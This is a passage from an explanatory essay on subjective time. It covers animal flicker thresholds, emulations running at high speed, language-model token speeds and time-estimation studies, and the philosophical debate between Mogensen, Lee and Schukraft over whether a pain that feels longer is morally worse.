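The threshold therefore measures the speed of vision, particularly its early stages. It might still be a rough sign of the nervous system's overall speed, since an animal that hunts flies gains little from fast eyes unless the rest of the system can keep up. *Does Critical Flicker-Fusion Frequency Track the Subjective Experience of Time?*, an online analysis, argues that natural selection should favour sharper temporal resolution where things move fast and the animal can respond usefully. If the response requires a conscious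 decision, faster experience should generally accompany the sharper resolution. The analysis limits any such link to species that live in bright places, rely heavily on sight and behave flexibly. The leatherback hunts jellyfish in deep, dark water, where an eye has to collect light for longer, so its low threshold probably reveals little about the rest of its mind.

The assassin fly is a better candidate for speed throughout the nervous system. It takes 6 to 9 milliseconds to process an image and prepare a response, according to Mogensen, while the light-sensitive cells in a human eye need 30 to 60 milliseconds just to start signalling the brain. A whole hunt lasts about a quarter of a second. But a fast response need not involve fast experience, or any experience. Artwohl's officers fired with little or no conscious thought, and a fly's strike may also be closer to a reflex than a decision.

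*The Subjective Experience of Time*, another online analysis, puts the chance that species differ in their experience of time to a morally relevant degree at about 70%. This estimate is a judgement based on behaviour, nervous systems, temporal resolution and human reports of altered time, and no known experiment could confirm it. Researchers could train a flycatcher to peck five seconds after a light comes on, but a bird whose internal clock had always run fast would still learn to peck on time. They could also measure how quickly it makes a series of choices, each of which depends on the one before. That would test more of the bird's mind than a flickering-light test does, but even if the bird chose quickly, researchers still wouldn't know whether five seconds *feel* longer to it than to us.

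## What human slow motion implies for minds on fast hardware

A bird and a person differ in so many ways that nobody could attribute a difference in their experience to speed alone. A computer program allows a cleaner comparison, because the same program can run on a slow machine or a fast one. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) use this fact to argue that some future minds could experience far more time than a human does in the same hour.

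### The falling mug

Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of a whole brain emulation, a hypothetical computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain. Engineers would scan the brain finely enough to record its nerve cells and their connections, combine the scan with a theory of how each type of cell behaves, and run the result on a powerful computer. In the example, the program is conscious, runs a thousand times faster than the original brain, and watches the world through a video camera. When somebody drops a coffee mug, the emulation sees it sink slowly towards the floor while it finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails. One second outside is 1,000 seconds for the emulation, or about 17 minutes.

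Bostrom and Yudkowsky use "subjective rate of time" to mean how much subjective time a mind lives through per second of clock time. At a million times human speed, a subjective year would take 31 seconds and a millennium about eight and a half hours. They think such speeds are physically possible because the brain's parts are slow. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second, while light travels two million times faster. This shows that a much faster brain is physically possible, but not that anyone knows how to build one.

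The emulation would need a high-speed camera to see what Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe. A mug takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table, which is nearly seven minutes for the emulation. An ordinary video camera takes 60 pictures a second, so the emulation would wait nearly 17 seconds for each new picture and see a slide show of about two dozen. To see a smooth fall, it would need a camera that takes tens of thousands of pictures a second. Email would also be frustrating, since a friend who replied within five minutes would keep the emulation waiting for three and a half days.

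In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest, without fully endorsing the idea, that the duration of an experience is clock time multiplied by speed of computation. This formula needs a reference speed. For an emulation, the obvious choice is the speed of the brain it copies, so one second of clock time at a thousand times that speed comes to 1,000 subjective seconds.

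### Racing thoughts and faster brains

Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish subjective time from a person's estimate of time. Someone who thinks it is one o'clock when it is a quarter past two has misjudged the time, but hasn't experienced less of it. They make a similar point about cocaine, which may make thoughts race so that more time seems to have passed, but probably doesn't much change the speed of the brain's basic computations. They suggest that the brain instead jumps more quickly from one thought to the next and spends less subjective time on each.

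Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose a thought normally takes 100 steps, each of which has to wait for the one before.

| | Thoughts per second | Neural steps per second | Steps per thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary brain | 4 | 400 | 100 |
| Brain on a stimulant | 8 | 400 | 50 |
| Emulation at twice the speed | 8 | 800 | 100 |

The drug user and the emulation both have eight thoughts a second, but only the emulation has a higher running speed, meaning that its underlying machinery completes more steps per second. Bostrom and Yudkowsky would therefore say that the emulation experiences two seconds of subjective time for each second on the clock, and the drug user only one.

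Phillips would presumably disagree about the drug user. On his view, an event seems to last longer when more thinking fits into it, and he doesn't ask how many neural steps each thought took. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give no argument for counting steps instead of thoughts. The choice makes no difference to their emulation, where both double, but it matters for people in danger. Norepinephrine may help a frightened person decide faster, but nothing suggests that it makes every nerve cell work at several times its usual speed. By Bostrom and Yudkowsky's standard, the survivor of a car crash is therefore much more like the drug user than the emulation.

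### From the car crash to the computer

Someone who has heard a crash survivor's story might overlook this difference. They might reason that people in accidents sometimes experience events in slow motion because their brains process things faster, so faster processing must mean more experience per second, and an AI on fast hardware must live through more time each second than a person does. Bostrom and Yudkowsky don't argue this way. The argument is tempting because the survivor's story seems to be a small real-life example of what the emulation does on a huge scale.

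Many people report slow motion, with and without danger, so it is plausible that they sometimes do experience it. But nobody has measured a large slowing while it was happening. The closest result is from Hagura's experiment, where a flicker looked less than 2% slower to volunteers.

The evidence that faster processing causes slow motion is weaker. The free-fall experiment rules out a large speed-up of early vision, at least if its volunteers felt time slow. Click trains speed up simple mental work, but they make moving objects look faster instead of slower. People on psilocybin say time slows down, yet they react more slowly. Thinking may still speed up in a real emergency, as Arstila and Phillips believe, but nobody has measured this.

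Inferring more experience per second from slow motion has a different weakness. If Arstila is right, felt slowing indicates only a *change* in speed relative to what the mind expects. A mind that had always run fast wouldn't feel it, and a person whose expectations were off could feel it without having any extra experience. Duration estimates don't measure how much a person has lived through either. Excitement rouses the body as fear does, but *The mind's clock in sport* reports that the more excited novice skydivers judged the jump to be shorter.

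Even if all these steps held for people, the conclusion about AI would not follow. A frightened brain could at most speed up in some respects. Stetson and colleagues proposed that subjective time has separable parts, which need not all change together. Whatever happens in a crash is a partial change, perhaps of tens of per cent, in a brain that evolved to run at one speed. We can't infer from that what would happen if every part of a mind ran a thousand times faster.

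The human evidence has little bearing on whether fast minds would live through more time.

### The same states in less time

Comparing two runs of the same program gives a better argument that a fast emulation experiences more per second than human slow motion in danger does. Suppose an emulation spends 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, reading a newspaper in a virtual room at the speed of the brain it copies. An engineer then resets the program and runs it again with the same inputs on a computer a thousand times faster. The program goes through the same sequence of states but finishes in one second. The emulation loses interest at the same paragraph, and if a virtual companion asks how long it has been reading, it gives the same answer, perhaps a quarter of an hour. If the slow run contained 17 minutes of experience, it is hard to see why the fast run would contain less.

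Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same computation in half the time produces the same subjective experience, in both quantity and quality, and that running a program twice produces twice as much experience as running it once. These claims are consistent because a computer that finishes the program in half the time can run it twice in the original time, and so produce twice as much experience per hour.

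The example of the falling mug needs one more step of argument, because the mug is in the real world, which doesn't speed up with the program. The fast emulation receives images that the original brain would never have received from a falling mug. But a second emulation, running at ordinary speed, would go through the same states if it watched a film of the mug slowed down a thousandfold. The second emulation would see slow motion, so the fast one should too.

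After enough years at this speed, the fast emulation might get used to seeing mugs fall slowly, much as Arstila thinks people get used to coffee. A falling mug would then look normal to it, but it could still read most of a newspaper before the mug landed. The argument from identical states is about how much the emulation lives through, which need not change when the feeling of slowness fades.

The argument assumes that a program can be conscious. Bostrom and Shulman accept this as substrate independence, the thesis that a mind can run on silicon as well as on nerve cells if the computation is right. Some theories of consciousness are incompatible with it. Integrated information theory, for example, ties consciousness to how the physical parts of a system affect one another, so it could imply that a perfect emulation has very little consciousness because of how the computer's circuits are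 wired. Bostrom and Shulman reject the theory because they think an account of consciousness should help explain why people talk about consciousness as they do, and a theory that lets consciousness vary independently of a mind's psychology can't do that.

The argument also assumes that experience depends on which states occur and in what order, not on how long they take by the clock. The dispute about Peacocke's double-speed Earth is essentially about this assumption. Someone who sides with Peacocke could say that the fast emulation has one second of experience and merely believes it has been reading for a quarter of an hour. No test could prove this wrong, because both runs would give identical answers.

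But Bostrom and Shulman's objection to integrated information theory applies here too. If clock time changed how long an experience felt without affecting anything the emulation thought, remembered or said, then what it said about felt duration would not depend on how long the experience really felt. We would have to wonder whether the same was true of our own reports. This is a good reason, though not proof, to accept the assumption.

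The argument doesn't depend on a particular theory of felt duration. If experience comes in frames, the fast run contains the same frames as the slow one. If felt duration depends on how much thinking fits into an event, as Phillips holds, that amount is also the same in both runs. On Lee's view, an experience has the duration it seems in retrospect to have had, and both runs leave the same impression. All three views give the same result because everything speeds up by the same factor, as with Quickly and Slowly.

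The same reasoning applies to interruptions. If the engineer pauses the program for an hour in the middle of a sentence, the emulation goes through the same states as before and notices nothing. An emulation that runs at a thousand times normal speed for one millisecond and then waits for 999 would therefore live through about one second per second. Its subjective speed depends on how much computation gets done over a period of clock time, not on how fast the processor runs when it is busy.

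### How fast a language model runs

Current language models run on fast hardware, but they aren't copies of anyone's brain, so they have no original speed to measure against. We would have to decide what to compare before we could say that such a model lives through more time per second than a human, assuming it has experiences at all.

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce a token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, one at a time, because each layer needs the result of the one below it. It then adds the new token to the text and starts again at the bottom. We can therefore measure its speed in at least two ways, by how many words it produces per second or by how many layers it works through in sequence per second.

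Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is a convenient example because its design is public. It has 93 layers and can generate 112.5 tokens a second in a single conversation, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). The layer count is still fairly current, since the model's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, also has 93 layers, according to *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* by the machine-learning writer Raschka.

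LMSYS also reached about 423 tokens a second with speculative decoding. A small, quick model guesses the next few tokens, and Kimi K3 checks the guesses in one pass through its layers and keeps the ones before the first it rejects. The text is the same as Kimi K3 would have written alone, but a single pass can produce several tokens, even though each pass is no faster.

The human baseline is ordinary speech, at about 150 words a minute, or 2.5 a second. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word. For serial steps, which have to wait for one another, the human baseline is Bostrom and Yudkowsky's figure for the fastest neurons, which fire 1,000 times a second, and each layer of Kimi K3 counts as one step.

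| | Person | Kimi K3, one token at a time | Kimi K3 with guessed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per second | 2.5 | 84 (34 times the person) | 317 (127 times) |
| Serial steps per second | 1,000 | 10,500 (10 times) | No more than 10,500 (about 10 times) |

An hour of Kimi K3 at its fastest amounts to more than five human days if words are the right measure of subjective time, but about ten human hours if serial steps are. Speculative decoding nearly quadruples the figure based on words without raising the one based on serial steps, if we don't count the small draft model's own steps.

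The number of serial steps also depends on what counts as a step. Nearly all of Kimi K3's layers have two parts that run one after the other, and counting these separately doubles the ratio to about 20. Most neurons fire far less often than 1,000 times a second. If a typical step of human thought takes 10 milliseconds, a person completes only 100 steps a second, which raises the original ratio of 10 to more than 100. Nothing about the model or the brain determines which of these counts to use.

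Word output is also an unreliable measure of subjective speed. A person's speaking rate is a poor guide to how much goes on in their head, and much of what people experience never turns into words. Models also differ in how much work they do for each word. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* describes how GLM-5.4, another Chinese model, sends every token through 28 of its layers twice. GLM-5.4 therefore takes 106 steps per token, compared with Kimi K3's 93, so it would complete 14% more steps at the same writing speed.

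LMSYS reports a speed of 2,633 tokens a second for each graphics processor, which is even easier to misread because it is the total for many conversations handled at once. A hundred people who each speak 2.5 words a second produce 250 words a second together, without any of them thinking faster.

### One model at two speeds

Comparing two runs of the same model at different speeds avoids most of these problems, and companies already sell such runs. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*, a page of independent test results, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro in a standard and a high-speed edition. Both score 46 on its intelligence index, but an average task takes the standard edition 38.6 minutes and the high-speed edition 16.3. Alibaba Cloud's *kimi/kimi-k2.7-code-highspeed* describes a fast edition of an earlier Moonshot model as the same model with output five to six times as fast.

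These products are the closest existing thing to Bostrom and Yudkowsky's sped-up emulation. If Kimi K3.1 Pro had experiences, and both editions carried out the same computation, the fast one would have about 2.4 times as much experience per minute and the same amount per task. We could work that out without knowing how either edition compares with a human.

However, the computation may not be the same. An edition that gets its speed from guessed tokens does extra work on guesses that it then discards. LMSYS found that in ordinary chat, Kimi K3 typically rejects five out of every eight tokens it checks. Bostrom and Shulman's principle covers the *same* computation done in less time, but here only the finished text is the same. The principle doesn't settle whether the work on rejected tokens adds to the model's experience, and no human case is similar enough to help.

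### What models can tell about their own speed

Asking a model how long something seemed to take may not be a reliable substitute for these calculations. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models to estimate how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks before starting it. GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times too long and GPT-4o's nearly four times, while two small open models tended to guess too low.

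Some estimates were closer when made after the task, but they were still unreliable. GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that had taken 19, and GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken eight. GPT-4o also estimated 30 seconds for multi-step jobs that had taken ten minutes. A steady difference between its time and ours couldn't produce both of GPT-4o's errors, although if a person made the first one, we might wonder whether time had slowed down for them.

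These are older models, and newer ones may guess better, but greater intelligence wouldn't solve the underlying problem. As Garikaparthi explains, a model has no access to its own speed. The same 200 tokens of code might take four seconds on one machine and 20 on another, and nothing in the text the model is working on shows the difference. The model can learn the time only if someone supplies it, for example by adding timestamps.

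Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that language models can perceive the passage of time. They showed six models pairs of chatbot answers of very different lengths and asked which had taken longer to write. The models chose correctly 67% to 92% of the time. But the longer answer was always the right choice, and the prompt stated that the same model had written both at a constant speed, so anyone could choose correctly by comparing the lengths. This is reasoning about time from text, and it works equally well for an answer that somebody else wrote years ago.

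Wang and colleagues also explain why a chatbot has little chance to notice the world slowing down. It does no processing between messages, so an hour's wait and a second's wait are the same to it unless the next message mentions the time. While it writes, it usually takes in nothing new from outside. Arstila and Phillips both attribute slow motion to how much happens outside relative to how much happens in the mind. However fast it runs, a chatbot in an ordinary conversation has no outside event, such as a falling mug, to compare with its own processing. A model that receives live video or controls a robot would have such events.

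### Models and human time illusions

Language models encode a great deal about how time feels to people. In *The Machine's Internal Clock*, Bao and Srikumar (2026) tested this with pairs of very short stories about events of equal length. In one pair, a woman spends the evening either doing various household tasks or lying on the floor watching a ceiling fan. The models had to judge which evening felt longer to her or, in other trials, which story felt longer to read.

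The stories covered five known illusions, including the oddball effect and the stretching of time by strong emotion. Sixty people answered 25 questions each, and 14 language models answered the same kinds of questions. People's choices reliably matched the psychological literature in seven of the ten combinations of illusion and viewpoint. The models leaned the same way wherever people did, but more heavily. On average, they chose the expected answer 17 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 12 to 21). For stories like Emily's, 70% of people's answers favoured the empty evening, compared with 84% of the models'.

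The illusion closest to slow motion in danger was an exception. The models did not differ reliably from people when one story was more frightening, surprising or tense than the other, so the study doesn't show that models exaggerate the slowing of time in emergencies.

It also doesn't show that the models have stronger illusions than we do. Suppose 70 out of 100 people think the evening with the fan would feel longer. A model that always gave the most popular answer would choose that evening every time, and would look more prone to the illusion than the people it learned from. Bao and Srikumar suggest a similar explanation. They also note that people answered on first intuition, which may have added random errors that weakened the human effects.

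Most of the effects remained when the researchers removed words that might give the answer away. One model, Qwen3-32B, referred to psychological research or a named theory in 39% of its written reasoning, but it chose the expected answer no more often in those cases than in the rest. The models may still have learned the pattern from text about psychology, since written reasoning may not reveal how a model reached its choice.

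The questions were about Emily's time and a reader's time, not the model's own. The models' answers resembled what a well-read person might say, which is why an AI's report that its own time had slowed would be weak evidence. Odd details, such as gunshots going quiet, lend some weight to a human survivor's story. But a language model has been trained on thousands of such stories, including ones with quiet gunshots, and could produce every detail of Heim's fall without having experienced anything.

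Kimi K3 writes 112.5 tokens a second, or 423 with speculative decoding, which doesn't change what the model writes. A user who asked it how long the last minute had felt would therefore be just as likely to get any particular answer at either speed, including a claim that the world was crawling by. A model with a live camera and a clock in view could do better. It could count the tokens it wrote while a mug fell and correctly report that there were more than usual. This would measure its running speed, which its engineers could have read from a log.

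## Whether a pain that feels longer is worse

Suppose the emulation in the mug example, which runs at a thousand times human speed, is in pain for one second by the clock and so lives through nearly 17 minutes of suffering. To conclude that this is far worse than one second of equally intense human pain, we must also assume that felt duration, rather than clock duration, determines how bad a pain is.

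### What depends on the answer

Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether it is more urgent to relieve a fast AI's pain than a human's. A ten-second delay would mean ten more seconds of pain for the human, but nearly three hours for an AI running at a thousand times human speed. They raise a similar problem about sentencing an emulated mind running at that speed to four years in prison. Four calendar years would feel to it like 4,000, while four years of its own time would pass in about a day and a half.

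Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose a Principle of Subjective Rate of Time, which says that whenever the duration of an experience matters for its own sake, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". The principle does not cover cases in which a pain's length matters for some other reason, such as making you miss a train. They acknowledge that they do not argue for the principle.

If the principle is right and flicker thresholds indicate the speed of experience, a flycatcher in pain suffers more each second than a person with an equally intense pain. The principle would also affect how we add up good and bad in human lives, because pain tends to feel longer than it is and enjoyment shorter. Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020), an unsigned post on a philosophy blog, concludes that measuring by clock time understates how bad all our bad experiences are and overstates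 how good all our good ones are. Mogensen notes that this could explain the philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld's claim that intense happiness can't make up for equally intense suffering of the same length, since the suffering may feel longer if length is measured by the clock.

In people, any adjustment for how long a pain feels would probably be modest. An experiment that Mogensen cites found that pain lengthened people's judgements of durations under a second by about a third of a standard deviation. Those judgements may not reflect how long anything felt.

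### Lee's two one-hour pains

Lee imagines a choice between two sessions of pain, each lasting an hour at the same constant intensity. Just before one session, all the neural processing in your brain doubles in speed. Lee says this hour would be subjectively just like two ordinary hours of the same pain, and that the commonsense choice is the other session.

A standard way of measuring pain doesn't justify that choice. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues proposed adding up the intensity of an experience over clock time. If the pain rates 6 out of 10 throughout, both sessions score 6 × 60 = 360. To justify preferring the ordinary hour, you would also have to multiply by the speed of the brain, which doubles the other session's score to 720.

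In Lee's example, the whole brain speeds up, including whatever produces pain. Nothing suggests that this happens in a car crash. So even people who share Lee's intuition needn't think that a survivor whose two-second fall felt like 20 seconds suffered ten times as much from an injury.

Lee doubts that the preference is justified. As with the short and long hums, each moment of one pain has an exact match in the other. The two sessions differ in how many thoughts accompany the pain and how long it seems to have lasted, but neither is a feature of the pain itself. A later impression of how long a pain lasted can't be what makes it bad, because it would be little comfort to hear that someone will later make the pain seem to have been short.

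Lee accepts that we may therefore have to revise our preferences about pain. This would be a large revision, because the same reasoning could undermine the ordinary preference for a five-minute pain over a fifteen-minute one. We could avoid this result by holding that clock time matters even though we don't feel it. Mogensen finds this view more plausible than it first appears.

### Why faster thoughts might not make a pain worse

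Mogensen presented his argument in a 2023 working paper, and the journal *Noûs* published the final version in November 2025. He begins by setting aside mistaken beliefs about how long a pain lasts, since someone who is in pain for six minutes but is convinced throughout that it has been only five is no better off for the mistake. If felt duration matters, it must therefore be something about the experience itself. Mogensen then considers what that something could be and asks whether we would care about it once it is described that way.

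On the relative view of duration, a fall feels long because the person falling does an unusual amount of thinking during it. If Heim had hurt his shoulder on the way down, it is hard to see why also thinking about his glasses and his lecture while it hurt would have made the pain worse. Mogensen allows that thoughts can make a pain more intense, for instance if they are full of dread or keep returning to the pain, and denies only that their speed matters in itself.

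A critic might say that this proves too much. Describing pain as nerve cells firing also makes it seem unimportant, yet pain matters even if it is nothing more than that. Mogensen answers that it is controversial whether pain is only nerve cells firing. The relative view, by contrast, explains felt duration in terms of thoughts and perceptions, which we already know from our own experience. If that explanation makes felt duration look unimportant, the reason can't be unfamiliar scientific vocabulary.

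This seems right about people in danger if the relative view is correct, but it is less persuasive about Lee's double-speed brain. The relative view is about how fast thoughts run compared with outside events, and it leaves out the processes that produce the pain. In Lee's example those processes speed up too, and that may be why we want to avoid that session.

### Why more frames might not make it worse

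If experience comes in frames, a pain that fills more frames might be worse. Mogensen objects that a continuous mind would have no frames to count. If we treated each unbroken stretch of its consciousness as a single frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for it than one second. Anyone who measures a pain's badness by counting frames therefore has to explain why it matters how finely an experience is divided.

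Mogensen finds two possible explanations. One depends on the view that pain gets disproportionately worse as it becomes more intense. Suppose its badness is the square of its intensity. A pain that alternates between 8 and 2 then has an average badness of (64 + 4) ÷ 2 = 34. A mind with slower frames might blur the same pain into a steady 5, with a badness of 25. Faster frames would make this pain worse but make no difference to a pain that really was steady.

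The other explanation assumes that we are unconscious for a moment between frames. A pain would then consist of short bursts with gaps that nobody notices. If each burst lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap *y*, the pain is present for *x* out of every *x* + *y* milliseconds. Packing the bursts closer together would make the pain worse, but only until the gaps are gone, so it could get worse by a factor of at most 1 + *y*/*x*.

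With bursts of 40 milliseconds and gaps of 60, pain could become at most two and a half times worse. For a digital mind's pain to be a million times worse than ours in the same second, we would have to be conscious for only about a millionth of our waking lives. The explanation also assumes that the bursts stay the same length as they become more frequent. If they shrink in proportion, the total time in pain doesn't change. Even if the explanation is otherwise right, the pain is worse because it fills more *clock* time, so felt duration still doesn't matter in itself.

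In a comment on Mogensen's online summary, *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a reader pointed out that the limit disappears if frames take no time, because any number of them can then fit into a second. Their total duration by the clock is zero, although the pain is surely not nothing, so it would make more sense to count them. Mogensen called this an interesting objection and compared it to the puzzle of events that have a probability of zero but can still happen. The reader also raised a physical difficulty, since a nerve impulse takes time and there may be no exact instant at which it occurs.

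### Simone at different speeds

Many people think the strongest reason to care about felt duration comes from simulations. Mogensen imagines that probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman called Simone throughout her life. After her death, engineers use the recording to simulate her whole life several times. One run finishes in less than an hour, while another takes decades. If the simulations are conscious, the experiences are the same in every run, as they were for the emulation that read the newspaper at two speeds. It seems to follow that every run is equally good or bad for the person living it, in which case clock time can't be what counts.

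Vacchablogga states the general principle behind this argument, which is that if two experiences are exactly alike for those who have them, they are equally good or bad. Mogensen agrees that if the simulated lives were equally good, felt duration would probably be the best explanation, but he denies that we have good reason to think they are.

His reply depends on what "can't tell the difference" means for experiences that take time. To compare two runs, we have to decide which moments in one correspond to which in the other. If we match them by the clock, Simone may be learning to walk in the slow run when she is already an old woman in the fast one, so the two experiences are easy to tell apart. If we match them by how far she has got in her life, the experiences are indistinguishable, but then we have assumed that her own time is the right measure.

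We could avoid choosing by calling two experiences indistinguishable if there is at least one way of pairing their moments so that the subject can't tell the members of any pair apart. Mogensen argues that pains that are indistinguishable in this sense can differ in how bad they are. Imagine a mind with almost no memory that feels a perfectly steady pain for one second, and another such mind that feels the same pain for two. Their moments can be paired like those of the two hums, by matching moment *t* of the shorter pain to moment 2*t* of the longer one, but the two-second pain is surely worse.

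### Whether the pairing ignores length

One reader objected that a pairing like this is a poor test of sameness, since the numbers between 0 and 1 can also be paired off with those between 0 and 2, though the two ranges are not the same. Mogensen replied that his test also requires the subject to be unable to distinguish the paired moments. That is a fair defence of his definition, but it doesn't settle whether a defender of the simulation argument needs to rely on that definition.

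A defender could point out that the pairing works because the pain is continuous, whereas a program on a digital computer runs in steps. If the program takes 1,000 steps to produce one second of pain, it needs 2,000 to produce two seconds at the same speed, and 1,000 steps can't be paired one to one with 2,000. But the fast and slow runs of Simone's life have the same number of steps. The defender can therefore say that two runs are equally bad if they match step for step, which makes the runs of Simone's life equally bad and the two-second pain worse than the one-second pain.

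Counting computational steps is a safe way to compare suffering only between runs of the same program. Engineers could simulate the same second of brain activity in 1,000 steps or, more finely, in 10,000, and it would be odd if the finer simulation hurt ten times as much.

A second argument for treating the runs as equal comes from the theory of computation. The Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, represents a computation as a sequence of states but does not represent how long each state lasts. If a mind is a computation, then, its speed shouldn't matter. Mogensen replies that critics have long considered the absence of time a defect of such models, because real thinking happens in time. This reply weakens the argument, since a model that leaves time out can't show that time is irrelevant, but it gives no reason to think that a slower run contains more suffering.

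If clock time counts, the simulation that takes decades contains far more suffering than the one that takes an hour, even though Simone remembers and says exactly the same things in both. Mogensen could reply that two minutes of pain are worse than one even for a mind without memory, which can never tell the difference. But such a mind normally goes through more states in two minutes than in one, while the slow Simone goes through no more states than the fast one.

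### What a slow processor does between steps

Engineers can slow a processor down by lowering its clock speed, the number of steps it takes per second. The signals for each step still travel as fast as before, but the processor waits longer before starting the next one. Another reader of Mogensen's summary suggested that this waiting matters no more than a period of unconsciousness.

Suppose the signals for each step take a fifth of a nanosecond (a billionth of a second). At four billion steps a second, a new step begins every quarter of a nanosecond, so the processor is active 80% of the time. At one billion steps a second, it is active only 20% of the time. The slow run takes four times as long but contains the same total activity. If pain is present only while signals are moving, the two runs contain the same amount of pain, even when measured in clock time. The slow emulation would then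 suffer less per second, as those who favour felt duration believe.

In a note, Mogensen similarly concedes that if experience comes in bursts, one might reject the assumption that pains fill more clock time in a slower run. He could reply that an emulation may stay in pain between steps, because the computer's memory holds its contents during the wait, much as a screen holds each picture until the next one arrives.

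But this reply implies that if an engineer pauses an emulation for eight hours while it has a headache, the headache lasts eight hours, because the emulation's memory holds the same contents throughout. Few people would accept that, since the emulation doesn't notice the pause. Lowering the clock speed only adds billions of tiny pauses, and if one long pause adds no pain, it is hard to see why these should.

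The argument doesn't cover every way of changing a computer's speed. Engineers could build a computer from parts that carry signals more slowly, so that each step takes longer. Someone who thinks clock time matters could say that this computer produces more pain and the one with pauses doesn't. On that view, the two could run the same program and finish at the same moment, yet their emulations could suffer different amounts because one computer works slowly and the other pauses. This is possible, but it seems strange for the badness of a life to depend on that difference.

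Mogensen isn't fully committed to clock time either. In the 2023 version of the paper, he gives some credence to the idea that neither clock time nor felt duration matters in itself, and that longer pains are worse for some other reason.

### Schukraft's analogy with intensity

Jason Schukraft made the most detailed case that pain is worse when it feels longer, in a 2020 analysis for Rethink Priorities, an organisation that studies how to allocate resources for helping animals and people. Schukraft treats the quality of an experience as the product of how intense it is and how long it feels. On this account, animals with a faster rate of experience have more "subjective moments" each second, and so suffer more in each second of equally intense pain. Schukraft estimates that songbirds and honeybees have two to ten times as many subjective moments per second as people.

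The main argument that a pain that feels longer is worse is an analogy with intensity. If two people receive the same electric shock and it hurts one of them more, that person is worse off, because the intensity they feel is what matters, not the voltage. Schukraft sees no reason to treat duration differently, so felt duration should matter more than the time on the clock.

In his online summary, Mogensen replies that the analogy compares the wrong things. If you touch a hot stove, the intensity of the burning sensation matters more than the temperature of the stove. Similarly, how long the burning lasts matters more than how long your hand was on the stove. But a clock can still measure how long the burning lasts. The claim that felt duration matters is about how long the burning *seems* to last. The matching claim about intensity would be that we should care about how intense a sensation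 seems instead of how intense it is, and Mogensen doubts that this even makes sense.

The reply shows that the analogy can't establish Schukraft's conclusion by itself. Someone can still use the analogy if they believe that a pain's felt length, like its intensity, is part of the experience rather than an opinion about it. The analogy therefore helps only those who already accept something like the felt length that Lee rejects.

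Schukraft also limits which distortions of time count. A boring afternoon seems long, but it contains no extra subjective moments, so it isn't worse in this respect. The same is true of an event that only seems long in retrospect. When someone with short-term memory loss stubs a toe, forgetting the pain doesn't make it less bad, and a vivid memory shouldn't make it worse either. If the memory account of felt slowing is right, people who say a crash lasted for ages didn't suffer more than its measured duration would imply.

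### 70% against 10 to 30%

Schukraft also puts a 70% probability on species differing in their experience of time to a morally relevant degree. The more precise claim in the body of the analysis is that, for at least half their waking lives, some animals have rates of experience at least twice as fast as some others. This version doesn't include moral relevance. Schukraft argues separately that such differences affect welfare, but doesn't lower the 70% to allow for doubt about that argument.

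Mogensen thinks a 10 to 30% chance that there are morally relevant differences is more plausible, though he says his view isn't very stable. He is no more sceptical than Schukraft about whether the differences exist. If the chance that they exist is 70%, Mogensen's range implies a chance of about 14 to 43% that existing differences matter morally. He concludes that we should give less weight than Schukraft's argument suggests to small, quick animals and fast digital minds, and more to slow animals such as leatherback turtles.

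The effect of this disagreement depends on how fast the mind is. The table gives the average weight of one second of pain, where a human second at the same intensity counts as 1. It assumes that the flycatcher experiences time 2.4 times as fast as we do, as its flicker threshold would suggest, and that the emulation is conscious. It also assumes that clock time is what matters if speed doesn't. Schukraft and Mogensen gave their percentages for animals, so applying them to an emulation is only an illustration.

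| Chance that speed counts | Pied flycatcher | Emulation at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.0 | 700 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 301 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 101 |

Mogensen's doubts remove most of the extra weight given to the flycatcher's pain. But even if there is only a 10% chance that speed matters, the emulation's pain still counts about a hundred times as much as a human's, because a small chance of a huge difference greatly raises the average.

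This average depends on whose pain we use as the unit. If one second of the emulation's pain counts as 1 instead, there is a 90% chance that a second of human pain counts the same and a 10% chance that it counts a thousandth as much. The average is then about 0.9, so the emulation's pain counts only slightly more than ours. The same 10% chance that gave us a strong reason to help the emulation first now gives us almost none.
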